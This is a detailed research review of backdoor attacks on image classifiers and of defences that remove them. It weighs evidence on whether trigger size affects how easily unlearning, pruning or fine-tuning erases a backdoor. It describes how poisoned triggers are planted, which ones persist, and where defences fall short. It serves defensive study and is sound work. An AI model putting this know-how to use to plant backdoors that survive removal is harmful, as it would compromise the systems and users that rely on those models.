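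With larger triggers, eight of the rival defences' 36 results got worse on both ASR and accuracy loss, seven got better on both, and 21 got better on one but worse on the other. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, for example, NAD's remaining ASR rose from 4.24% to 8.95%, but its accuracy loss fell from 14.81 to 12.40 points. The larger trigger may have been harder to remove, or NAD may have changed those models less.

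A second difficulty is that the drop in accuracy depends on the model's starting accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) examined public results for CIFAR-10 in which the backdoored models' starting accuracies spanned 31 points. After fine-tuning or NAD, the models' accuracies were all within 3.5 points of one another. These defences therefore largely determine the final accuracy, so models that start higher lose more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, NAD's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similarly stable, between 66.8% and 70.9% for every attack and trigger size.

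Starting accuracies in that experiment varied by less than two points on CIFAR-10, but many of the differences in accuracy loss between trigger sizes are just as small. With BadNets, BaEraser lowered accuracy by 4.50 points at 3x3 and 3.70 points at 7x7. The loss was smaller at 7x7 because that model had started 0.92 points lower. The repaired models were almost equally accurate, at 79.31% for 3x3 and 79.19% for 7x7.

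Xu and colleagues also ran defences on "twins", models trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. Seven defences lowered the twins' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points on average, and an eighth lowered it by 33 points. Part of the usual accuracy loss is therefore damage that the defence would do even to a model without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

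### Trading accuracy for a lower ASR

BaEraser's penalty, whose strength depends on the ratio β/α, protects accuracy but leaves more of the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues' results for BadNets on CIFAR-100 show how large this trade-off can be.

| β/α | ASR after removal | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.36% | 9.71 points |
| 0.1 | 1.33% | 6.67 points |
| 1 | 2.96% | 5.81 points |
| 10 | 10.75% | 3.85 points |
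| 100 | 29.60% | 1.45 points |

A defender can have an ASR near zero or an accuracy loss near one point, but not both. In this pair, changing the ratio moved ASR by 29 points, while enlarging the trigger from 3x3 to 7x7 moved it by 1.6. With only one result per size, a lower ASR could mean that the backdoor was easier to remove or that the defence gave up more accuracy to remove it. A fair comparison would measure the accuracy lost at each trigger size for the same ASR. Combining both measures in one score, as *Selective Amnesia* (2022) does with Fidelity, would not solve this, because the score would still reflect a single setting.

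Liu and colleagues varied the ratio only for 3x3 triggers. Their MNIST results at a ratio of 1 match those in the main comparison exactly, so 1 appears to be the default. A rough version of the fair comparison is possible on CIFAR-10, where the 3x3 results at a ratio of 0.1 have almost the same ASR as the 7x7 results at the default.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR, 3x3 (ratio 0.1) | Cost, 3x3 | ASR, 7x7 (default) | Cost, 7x7 |
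|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.69% | 4.64 points | 4.66% | 3.70 points |
| TrojanNN | 8.43% | 15.68 points | 8.23% | 10.30 points |
| IMC | 9.29% | 16.17 points | 8.81% | 11.67 points |

For TrojanNN and IMC, the models lost about five points less accuracy with the larger trigger when unlearning reached the same ASR. This is the best support in the paper for BaEraser removing larger triggers more easily, and the simple averages understate it. The BadNets difference again comes from the lower starting accuracy, since the repaired models scored almost the same (79.17% and 79.19%).

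Results on the other datasets are less consistent. On CIFAR-100, removing the 7x7 TrojanNN trigger left an ASR of 5.20% with a loss of 4.91 points, compared with 6.64% and 7.60 points for the 3x3 trigger at a ratio of 0.1. The 7x7 BadNets trigger was slightly worse on both measures than the 3x3 one at a ratio of 1. On MNIST, removing the 7x7 BadNets trigger left an ASR of 1.08% and lost 1.05 points, while removing the 3x3 trigger at a ratio of 100 left an ASR of 0.51% and lost only 0.05 points.

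The paper reports no such results across several settings for the rival defences, so readers can't tell from it whether these defences would lose more accuracy at a fixed ASR as trigger size increases.

### How much the results vary by chance

Without a measure of spread, readers have to estimate the noise from other evidence. One clue comes from the main comparison and the ratio tests, which both include BaEraser at its apparent default on 3x3 triggers. On the two CIFAR datasets, their results differ by up to about one point of ASR. For IMC on CIFAR-10, for example, one table has 12.55% and the other 11.52%. BaEraser's average improvement from 3x3 to 7x7 was 0.8 points, which is smaller than the largest of these differences.

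Hsieh and colleagues reran BaEraser three times on each of eight triggers and did report the spread. Their score, which rewards both a low ASR and high accuracy, varied by 1.6 points either way for one trigger and 19.3 for another. In the white-square test described earlier, where BaEraser reduced ASR to 3.8%, the spread was 2.4 points.

If individual runs in Liu and colleagues' experiment also had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, an average of five runs would have a standard error of 2.4/√5, or about 1.1 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.5 points, so a change would need to reach about 3 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise. Four of BaEraser's 12 changes were that large, and all four were improvements: BadNets and IMC on CIFAR-10, and TrojanNN and IMC on CIFAR-100. The estimate is rough because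 it takes the spread from one trigger on a different model, but it suggests that BaEraser's improvement on CIFAR may be more than noise.

The noise for the rival defences is harder to judge. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the remaining ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. The rivals' large rises on CIFAR-10 and large falls on CIFAR-100 could therefore be real effects of the dataset or just variation between runs.

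### Small triggers and weak models

The largest trigger in the experiment covered less than 5% of a CIFAR image. Size could have an effect that does not show up in so narrow a range, and the results do not show what happens with triggers that cover a quarter of the image or all of it. Other experiments often use just one small trigger. For instance, *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) used a 5x5 patch for BadNets on CIFAR-10 instead of BackdoorBench's default 3x3 patch.

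The models were also weak, averaging 83.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 before removal. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which appeared a month after BaEraser, backdoored models for the same dataset started at 94% to 95%.

How a model was trained can affect whether a defence works. Xu and colleagues trained BadNets models in two ways that differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When the rate shrank during training, as is usual, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced ASR to 5% or less in all 33 tests. When it stayed constant, they succeeded in only 15 of 33. Clean models trained at a constant rate were also 2.6 points less accurate. The high ASR that fine-pruning left in Liu and colleagues' tests may therefore be partly due to how they trained the models, regardless of trigger size.

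NAD's results raise a similar doubt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 14.4 points, even though it had 5% of the clean data. Li and colleagues gave NAD only 1% in their own tests, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.69 points. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, NAD reduced ASR to 1% on a BadNets attack that assigned a different wrong label to each class, and accuracy fell by 5 points, from 94.63% to 89.63%. Liu and colleagues thus compared trigger sizes using a version of NAD that lost about three times as much accuracy as it did in the other papers, and trigger size might affect a well-tuned version differently.

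## Do larger triggers leave a stronger mark on the network's neurons?

Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on larger triggers affecting more neurons, and more deeply, so that pruning has more neurons to delete and fine-tuning has deeper memories to overwrite. Other experiments show that larger triggers are easier for a model to learn, but only up to a point. There is much less evidence about neurons, and none of it isolates the effect of trigger size.

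### How fast a model learns the trigger

If a larger trigger is a more distinct feature, a model should learn it sooner. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this by phasing in the poisoned images gradually. They trained models to minimise

L(clean images) + β L(poisoned images) + λ Ω(w)

Each L is the model's error on one group of training images. Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. β sets how much the poisoned images count in training, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The backdoor learning curve plots the trained model's error on triggered test images against β. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned images count very little.

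Cinà and colleagues summarise the initial drop in one number, the backdoor learning slope:

θ = -(2/π) arctan(∂L/∂β), measured at β = 0

The arctangent keeps the result between -1 and 1. If the error on triggered images does not change as β rises from zero, θ is 0. If the error falls at a rate of 1, θ is 0.5, and at a rate of 10 it is about 0.94.

They then doubled the trigger's side length, from 3x3 to 6x6 pixels on handwritten digits and from 8x8 to 16x16 on CIFAR-10. The models learned the larger triggers faster, especially when the penalty on large weights was weak. Making a whole-image trigger more visible had the same effect.

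This method can detect differences that don't show up in the attack success rate (ASR), because the error can keep falling after the model has switched to the attacker's label.

The size tests used linear classifiers and support vector machines, which are much simpler than the networks most backdoor defences repair. Each model separated only two classes, such as 7s and 1s or aeroplanes and frogs, and for CIFAR-10 the inputs were features from a pretrained network. Cinà and colleagues also plotted curves for a deep network, ResNet18, and calculated slopes for it and the larger ResNet50. But in those tests the trigger covered the whole image, and they varied the share of poisoned images and the length of training instead of trigger size. The slope distinguished poorly between these networks. With β raised to 1, it ranged only from 0.90 to 0.94, while the backdoor's success rate ranged from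 42% to 95%.

### Learning faster with smaller changes

A model that learns a trigger quickly does not necessarily change more in the process. We can see why with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the trigger turns black pixels (0) white (1), and the attack succeeds once the trigger adds 9 to the score for the attacker's class.

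| Trigger | Weights that change | Change in each | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6x6 | 36 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a standard measure of how far the weights have moved. The larger trigger changes four times as many weights, but each by only a quarter as much, so the overall change is half as large. A penalty on large weights therefore hinders learning the larger trigger less, which would help explain why the simple models learned it faster. In this example, the larger trigger affects more neurons, but less deeply.

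To track how far the weights moved, Cinà and colleagues measured the overall size of the weights as β rose and the angle between the new weights and those of the clean model. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor. In a digit classifier, the growth was concentrated in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. When they repeated the test with larger triggers, the backdoor worked more often, but they describe the weight changes as similar.

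The most direct evidence available doesn't support the idea that larger triggers leave a stronger mark, but it doesn't rule this out for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues left deep networks out of this test because the importance of a weight in them depends on its layer, so a single measure of distance would mean little.

### Size stops mattering once the trigger is easy to see

Experiments on deep networks have mostly measured ASR, and their results seem to differ on how much size matters. In a 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models on three datasets and concluded that trigger size affects ASR more than the share of poisoned images does. When 1% of the images were poisoned with a black square in the bottom right corner, widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised a ResNet's ASR from 40% to over 90%. With a similar square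 in the top right corner, GoogLeNet's ASR rose from about 10% to over 80%.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Pang and colleagues, who saw a small rise, less than 10% for most attacks, as triggers grew from 2x2 to 5x5 pixels. When attacks succeeded, their networks' average confidence in the attacker's label was close to 100% at every trigger size.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested the widest range of trigger sizes. They trained networks to drive a simulated racing car by imitating recorded driving, and placed a red square in the corner of some frames in which the recorded driver was accelerating. After training, the square made the network accelerate. The square's width ranged from 1 pixel to 96, the full width of the frame. The backdoor's reliability rose quickly as the square grew, then levelled off at around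 5x5 pixels. In a second sweep, with four times as many poisoned frames, it also levelled off between 5 and 10 pixels.

Comparing the triggers by their share of the image removes most of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Share of the image covered | Effect of a larger trigger on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 0.16% to 0.64% | Sharp rises in many settings |
| Kalra and colleagues | 0.01% to 100% | A rise up to about 0.3%, then almost none |
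| Pang and colleagues | 0.4% to 2.4% | A rise of less than 10% for most attacks |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.9% to 4.8% | About 98% or more at every size |

The large effects come from very small triggers. Abad and colleagues' largest square covered less of the image than Liu and colleagues' smallest. Past a certain size, the network recognises the trigger almost every time, so making it larger can't raise ASR much. Kalra and colleagues suggest that at that size the first layers can separate frames with the patch from frames without it.

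The threshold differs between experiments. Abad and colleagues kept most of each network's weights fixed and poisoned at most 2% of the images, which makes a backdoor harder to plant, so trigger size could still matter when the trigger covered 0.6% of the image. Kalra and colleagues used a bright red square on a racing track, which is an easy pattern to learn. Even with a 3x3 square, under 0.1% of the frame, their networks accelerated in 96% of the frames that contained it, compared with 31% for networks trained without the trigger. When the trigger was a square of random grey noise of the same size, the networks accelerated in only 80% of the frames.

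Saturation also explains why two studies disagree. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the share of poisoned images may matter more than trigger size, while Abad and colleagues concluded the reverse. Most of the patches in the driving test were already large enough to work, so changing their size did little. In Abad and colleagues' tests, the smaller squares often failed, and size mattered a lot. They also found that poisoning more images could help the smallest squares considerably but hardly affected the largest. Each factor seems to matter mainly when the other is too weak to plant the backdoor reliably.

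Small triggers on medical images show a similar pattern. *Explainability Matters* (2021) describes black triggers of 1x1 to 4x4 pixels on chest X-rays, with 40% of the training images poisoned. Attacks succeeded more often with triggers larger than 2x2, but even a single-pixel trigger could reach a high success rate.

### Other ways to make a trigger distinct

How easily a network learns a trigger depends on more than the trigger's area. When Pang and colleagues scattered a trigger's nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square, the success rate of BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6%, far more than most attacks gained from a larger square. In their test of a single opaque pixel, the IMC attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time, but an attack that imitates reflections in glass succeeded only 77.7% of the time.

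A larger trigger can do worse if it is fainter. On ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, Pang and colleagues found that the BadNets attack succeeded 90.0% of the time with an opaque 3x3 square. With a 7x7 square at a transparency of 0.8, it succeeded 11.4% of the time, which is about chance.

Abad and colleagues saw the same with triggers that cover the entire image. They tested SSBA, which adds faint noise tailored to each image, and WaNet, which bends the image slightly. With 2% of the images poisoned, SSBA reached at most 90% and WaNet 59%, compared with 99% for a small solid square. With 0.5% poisoned, the figures for SSBA and WaNet were 50% and 12%.

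Some researchers use "size" to mean a trigger's strength instead of its area. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reports that a "larger trigger size" makes attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more effective, but the experiment changed the triggers' pixel values, not the number of pixels. The paper also measures a trigger's effect on each part of the input by dividing the change it makes by how much that part normally varies. By this measure, one white pixel stands out far more in the corner of a handwritten digit image, which is almost always black, than in a photograph of a cloudy sky.

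A larger trigger may still be more distinct than a smaller one with the same colour and transparency. But ASR has already levelled off at all three of Liu and colleagues' trigger sizes, so any difference that affects removal has to be inside the network.

### How many neurons a backdoor needs

Wang and colleagues looked for backdoor neurons in the second-to-last layer of their models. They ran clean and triggered images through each model and ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed between the two. When they kept only the top 1% and set all the others to zero, the trigger still worked.

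Deleting that 1% did not stop the attack. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues had to delete roughly the top-ranked 30% of the layer's neurons to bring ASR close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. Models for recognizing handwritten digits and the faces of 65 public figures needed between 10% and 30% deleted. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top ones are gone. A defender may therefore have to remove far more neurons than are needed to activate the backdoor.

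Pruning a backdoor lowers clean accuracy more when the pruned neurons also process clean images. In a face-recognition model called YouTube Face, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them served both clean images and the backdoor. Pruning there cut ASR to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues then pruned the last convolutional layer instead. In all four BadNets models, including this one, ASR fell below 1% after they had deleted at most 8% of the neurons, and accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points. The share of neurons a backdoor appears to use can therefore depend on which layer is examined.

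The count also depends on which trigger the defender uses to rank the neurons. In a model with a TrojanNN backdoor, Wang and colleagues ranked them with a reconstructed trigger and pruned 30% of them. The reconstructed trigger then worked 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3%.

The table lists their figures for the average activation of the top 1% of neurons on clean images and on images with the attacker's trigger, in order of trigger size.

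| Model | Share of the image covered | Clean images | Triggered images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face (BadNets) | 1.0% | 137.21 | 1172.29 | 8.5 |
| Public figures (BadNets) | 1.1% | 5.38 | 25.88 | 4.8 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 1.6% | 42.86 | 304.05 | 7.1 |
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 2.0% | 1.19 | 4.74 | 4.0 |
| Faces, square (TrojanNN) | 7% | 2.14 | 17.11 | 8.0 |
| Faces, watermark (TrojanNN) | 7% | 1.20 | 13.97 | 11.6 |

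Among the BadNets models, the ratio does not rise with the trigger's share of the image. The two largest triggers have high ratios, but they come from TrojanNN, which designs triggers to excite particular neurons, so the attack itself could explain their high ratios. The models also differ in their data and architecture. Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger in a single model to study detection, but they did not report neuron activity.

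### Counting by pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, located backdoor neurons more precisely. They use gradient ascent on 500 clean images to make the model unlearn how to classify them, which leaves the backdoor mostly intact. Then they try to restore clean accuracy by adjusting only a multiplier between 0 and 1 on each filter. Filters whose multipliers drop towards zero are probably part of the backdoor, and the defender deletes them from the original model.

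On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, deleting 41 filters was enough.

| Filters deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |
| 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

The 41 filters are less than 1% of the network's total of about 4,800. The backdoor still worked fairly well after the first 23 deletions and then collapsed, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of redundancy.

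Li and colleagues repeated this for 12 attacks, which allows a rough comparison between small and whole-image triggers. The method deleted 40, 41 and 48 filters for the three attacks whose triggers cover only part of the image, and an average of 87 for the nine whose triggers span it. The higher average is consistent with larger triggers affecting more neurons, but the lowest count of all, 28, was for Blend, which covers the whole image with a fixed pattern of random pixels. The highest, 155, was for FC, which is designed to make the features of poisoned images collide with those of clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that complex attacks create more backdoor neurons, and their figures fit that explanation better than one based on area.

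These counts are not exact measures of how many neurons a backdoor uses. The method keeps deleting filters until clean accuracy has fallen by about two points, so it may remove more than it needs to. Another method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, deleted 94 filters for the same BadNets attack. The filters' location also matters. When Li and colleagues searched only the last quarter of the network's blocks, they deleted 55 filters and still left an ASR of 6.5%. Their tests of 3x3, 5x5 and 10x10 pixel triggers could have settled the question, but they reported only ASR and clean accuracy for them.

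### The neuron separation ratio

Pang and colleagues measure how far a trigger changes which neurons are most active. In the second-to-last layer, they find the k most active neurons for clean images (N_c) and for triggered images (N_t), and calculate

neuron separation ratio = 1 - |N_t ∩ N_c| / |N_t ∪ N_c|

The top of the fraction counts the neurons in both groups, and the bottom counts those in at least one. The ratio is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if they have no neurons in common. If k is 100 and the groups share 58 neurons, together they contain 142 different neurons, so the ratio is 1 - 58/142, or 0.59.

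Pang and colleagues found this value for BadNets. In a clean model the ratio was 0.03, meaning the same neurons were the most active with or without the trigger. The next table lists the ratios for six attacks alongside the results of fine-pruning.

| Attack | Ratio before fine-pruning | Ratio after | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.59 | 0.20 | 82.9 points |
| TrojanNN | 0.61 | 0.19 | 86.5 points |
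| Reflection Backdoor | 0.65 | 0.27 | 89.1 points |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.61 | 0.37 | 27.6 points |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 0.54 | 0.18 | 84.5 points |
| IMC | 0.64 | 0.38 | 26.9 points |

The ratio before pruning does not predict how well pruning works. TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor both start at 0.61, but fine-pruning lowered TrojanNN's ASR three times as much as Latent Backdoor's. Pang and colleagues attribute this difference to how the attacks use neurons: TrojanNN builds its trigger around a few selected neurons, while Latent Backdoor and IMC optimise the attack over all neurons.

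This supports part of Liu and colleagues' reasoning. A backdoor that involves more neurons does seem harder to prune. In these attacks, though, the attacker's training method spread the backdoor through the network, and Pang and colleagues did not report the ratio for different trigger sizes.

Even if they had, the ratio could have missed the effect. It always compares groups of the same size, k, so it cannot show whether a trigger excites 200 neurons or 2,000. It also ignores how strongly each neuron in the top k responds. A larger trigger could therefore excite more neurons, and excite them more strongly, without changing the ratio.

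### Why more pixels need not mean more neurons

The idea that a larger trigger affects more neurons has some basis in how image networks work. A convolutional layer slides filters, often 3x3 pixels, across the image, and each filter calculates one number at each position from the pixels beneath it. A 3x3 filter overlaps a square trigger k pixels wide at k + 2 positions in each direction, so the trigger can affect the filter's output at (k + 2)² positions. That is 25 positions for a 3x3 trigger, 49 for a 5x5 and 81 for a 7x7. If the trigger is in a corner, the edge of the image cuts off some of these, leaving (k + 1)² positions, or 16, 36 and 64.

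The relative difference between trigger sizes shrinks in deeper layers. Each further 3x3 layer spreads the trigger's influence by one position in every direction, so a k x k trigger can reach (k + 2n)² positions after n layers.

| Layers | 3x3 trigger | 5x5 trigger | 7x7 trigger | 7x7 divided by 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 169 | 225 | 289 | 1.7 |
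| 10 | 529 | 625 | 729 | 1.4 |

The 7x7 trigger has 5.4 times the area of the 3x3 one, but after ten layers it can influence only 1.4 times as many positions. Real networks also shrink the grid of positions in later layers, so in the last layers, where fine-pruning usually removes neurons, either trigger may be able to influence the entire grid.

A larger trigger can activate a filter at more positions without activating more filters. The outputs of one filter form a channel, and researchers who prune convolutional layers normally delete whole channels. If one filter detects the trigger, a defender can remove that filter with a single deletion, whether it responds at 25 positions or 81. Li and colleagues' 41 "neurons" are channels in this sense, so on a 32x32 grid, deleting one removes 1,024 outputs. A larger trigger would require more pruning only if it involved more channels. That could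 happen if it contained edges, corners and colours that a smaller one lacked, but enlarging a plain white square only adds more white.

A larger trigger could still have a stronger effect on each channel. Networks such as ResNet18 average each channel over all its positions just before the final decision. On a 32x32 grid, a filter that responds with strength 1 at 25 positions and 0 elsewhere averages 0.024, while one that responds at 81 positions averages 0.079. If nothing else changed, the larger trigger would push the network about three times as hard towards the attacker's label.

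But training keeps adjusting the weights until the trigger reliably produces the attacker's label, so a smaller trigger may end up with larger weights. As in the linear classifier, the smaller trigger could then leave the stronger mark. We can't tell from the architecture alone which of these effects is stronger.

### The missing measurement

A brief search found no study that varies only the trigger's size and measures how many neurons it affects or how strongly they respond. Such a study may exist, but none of the experiments above is one.

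The closest evidence is a pair of images in Abad and colleagues' 2023 study. They took one CIFAR-10 picture, added a black square 4% or 8% as wide as the picture, and showed the output of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network. The larger square changed the output visibly more. However, the attack with the smaller square had failed, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 20%, so the comparison is between a network with a working backdoor and one without. Abad and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether they froze AlexNet's convolutional layers during training. If the layers were frozen, the backdoor could not have affected their output, and the two outputs differ only because the larger square hides more of the picture.

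## Why might a larger trigger be easier to unlearn when it is known and harder when it is not?

A calculation with a linear model shows how a larger trigger could be easier to unlearn for a defender who has it, but neither easier nor harder for one who doesn't. This is only an illustration, because a linear model has no hidden neurons and is far simpler than an image network.

### Planting and unlearning a trigger in a linear model

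Suppose a linear classifier like the one described earlier, with one weight per pixel, scores images for "aeroplane". The trigger is a k x k square that raises the brightness of its pixels from 0 to a. This adds S to the score, where S is a times the sum of the k² weights under the square. If S is large enough, the model classifies the image as "aeroplane" whatever else is in it.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. When an image has the trigger, every weight under the square changes by ηga, where η is the learning rate and g is how strongly the loss pushes the score up or down. The trigger then multiplies each of these k² changes by a, so

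change in S = η g a² k²

If a is 1 and ηg is 0.1, one step moves S by 0.9 for a 3x3 trigger and by 4.9 for a 7x7 one, 5.4 times as much. The model therefore learns and unlearns the larger trigger faster. If S starts at 9 and g stays constant, unlearning takes ten steps for the small trigger and two for the large one. In practice g varies with the score, but it varies in the same way for both triggers, so the model still learns and unlearns the larger one faster.

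This could explain why gradient ascent would converge faster on larger triggers, as Liu and colleagues proposed for BaEraser. But the formula applies equally to the alternative of training on recovered triggers with the true labels.

Larger steps can also overshoot. With the 7x7 trigger, five steps would take S from 9 to -15.5, and the model would then avoid "aeroplane" whenever the square appeared, even on real aeroplanes. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reports a result that may reflect the same effect in graph networks, which classify sets of linked points. As triggers grew from 5% to 50% of the original graph's size, an unlearning defence called ABL often caused too much forgetting. The paper's own method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 0% at every size.

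Planting a larger trigger takes a smaller overall change in the weights, as in the earlier example. In general, the smallest change that produces a given S is S/(ak²) for each weight and S/(ak) overall.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only clean images. If the pixels in that corner are always black, as in most pictures of handwritten digits, a step on clean images leaves the weights there unchanged, so S stays the same whatever the trigger's size. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so reduces S by the same fraction for every trigger.

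| With a = 1, ηg = 0.1 and S = 9 at the start | 3x3 trigger | 7x7 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight needed to plant the backdoor | 1 | 0.18 |
| Overall size of that change | 3 | 1.3 |
| Fall in S from one unlearning step with the trigger | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Fall in S from one step on clean images | 0 | 0 |
| S after 1,000 steps of weight decay at 0.05% a step | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the corner isn't always black, clean images change the weights under the trigger. S then changes in proportion to the total brightness of the clean pixels in the square's area, which is usually greater for a larger square. S can rise or fall, depending on the images' labels, but this gives no reason to expect larger triggers to survive unlearning better.

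The linear model thus explains why larger triggers are faster to unlearn when they are known, but it does not predict that they are harder to remove by fine-tuning without the trigger. If they are harder to remove this way, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as nonlinear responses or neurons that respond to both clean images and the trigger.

### Stronger triggers in trained models

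The calculation assumed that S is the same for both triggers. A model trained on poisoned images settles on its own value, which Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked out for regularised linear models, in which training penalises large weights. For the squared-error loss, the weight that the model places on the trigger is approximately

h = Aα / (B + Cα²)

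Here α is the trigger's strength, and A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the share of poisoned images and the penalty. The weight on the trigger rises with α at first, peaks, and then falls roughly as 1/α. A strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that putting more weight on it barely reduces the loss.

For the square trigger, α corresponds to ak, the length of the trigger as a vector of pixel values. If A, B and C are all 1, widening the trigger from 3x3 to 7x7 lowers h from 0.30 to 0.14 but raises αh, the trigger's total effect on the score, only from 0.90 to 0.98. In this model, enlarging the trigger soon stops making the backdoor much stronger, while the weights that carry it keep shrinking.

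Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's strength, so applying their result to its area is an inference that assumes a linear model. It also assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the features that distinguish the classes, which they consider typical of small patches. They found a similar peak in a deep network, ResNet18, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2x2 trigger in the corner. As they made the trigger stronger in training and kept its strength fixed in testing, the attack's success rose and then declined.

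Nonlinearity can make trigger size matter more for learning. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed a simple two-layer network that processes an image in separate patches, with the trigger filling one of them. They estimated that the time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to

n / (n_p σ ‖v‖³)

where n is the number of training images, n_p the number of poisoned ones, σ the scale of the random starting weights, and ‖v‖ the length of the trigger. In the linear model, the time falls with the square of the length. Here it falls with the cube, because a longer trigger also gets a stronger response from the starting weights, and a stronger response speeds up learning. Lengthening the trigger by a factor of 7/3, the ratio of a 7x7 square to a 3x3 one, would make learning 12.7 times faster instead of 5.4.

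The extra advantage may not carry over to unlearning. In Li and Liu's network, a neuron's response becomes linear once it is strong, so the first unlearning steps on a well-learned trigger would scale with the square again. Li and Liu analyzed only how the network learns the trigger.

### Label error and overlap

The neural tangent kernel extends the linear calculation to real networks. If training changes the weights only slightly, from w₀ to w, the network's output for an image x is approximately

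f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + φ(x) · (w - w₀)

The gradient φ(x) lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The kernel compares two images by multiplying their gradients weight by weight and adding up the results:

K(x, x') = φ(x) · φ(x')

A training step on one image also changes the output for the other if K is large, but has no effect on it if K is zero. In the linear model, φ(x) is the image itself, so the kernel of the trigger with itself is a²k², the factor that made larger triggers faster to unlearn.

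*Selective Amnesia* uses this kernel to analyse forgetting, which it defines as the squared change in a network's outputs on images X after further training on another set, F. In slightly simplified notation, the result is

forgetting = ‖ K(X, F) [K(F, F) + λI]⁻¹ r ‖²

The label error r is the difference between the labels in F and the network's current outputs. K(X, F) is the overlap between X and F. The term in brackets adjusts for overlap among the training images, and λ is a constant that limits how far the weights move.

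With one image in each set, the change in output is K(X, F) r / (K(F, F) + λ). Suppose K(F, F) is 100, λ is 0, and K(X, F), the overlap between a triggered image and a clean frog image, is 10. If the network's "frog" output for the clean image is already 0.95 and the label is 1, the error r is 0.05, and the output for the triggered image changes by 0.005. If the label is instead 0, meaning "not a frog", the error is -0.95 and the output changes by -0.095, which is 19 times as large and in the opposite direction.

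Fine-tuning on clean images often removes little of the backdoor because a well-trained network already classifies most of those images correctly, so the errors and the resulting weight changes are small. More clean images do not necessarily help. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on all available clean images often remained in a "backdoor region" where the loss on triggered images was still low.

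SEAM, the method in *Selective Amnesia*, makes the label errors large on purpose. It first trains the network on a few clean images with random wrong labels, drawing new labels for each pass. On CIFAR-10, this continues until accuracy on those images falls below 20%. SEAM then trains on a different clean set with correct labels until accuracy recovers to 97% of its original level. In the main tests, the first step used 0.1% of the training data and the second used 10%.

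In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network initially had 92% accuracy and a 99% ASR. In each of ten tests, the researchers trained this network for one pass on 1,000 clean images, with wrong labels on 100 images in the first test, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. Both accuracy and ASR fell towards zero as the number of wrong labels rose, with ASR falling slightly faster. This supports the role of label error, but the experiment did not vary the overlap or the size of the trigger.

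The full method also did much better than fine-tuning. The paper compares methods by Fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus ASR after removal, divided by the original clean accuracy. With clean data equal to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, SEAM scored 96%, neural attention distillation (NAD) 81%, and fine-tuning the last two layers 44%. With 0.1%, SEAM still scored 85%, while NAD fell to 19%.

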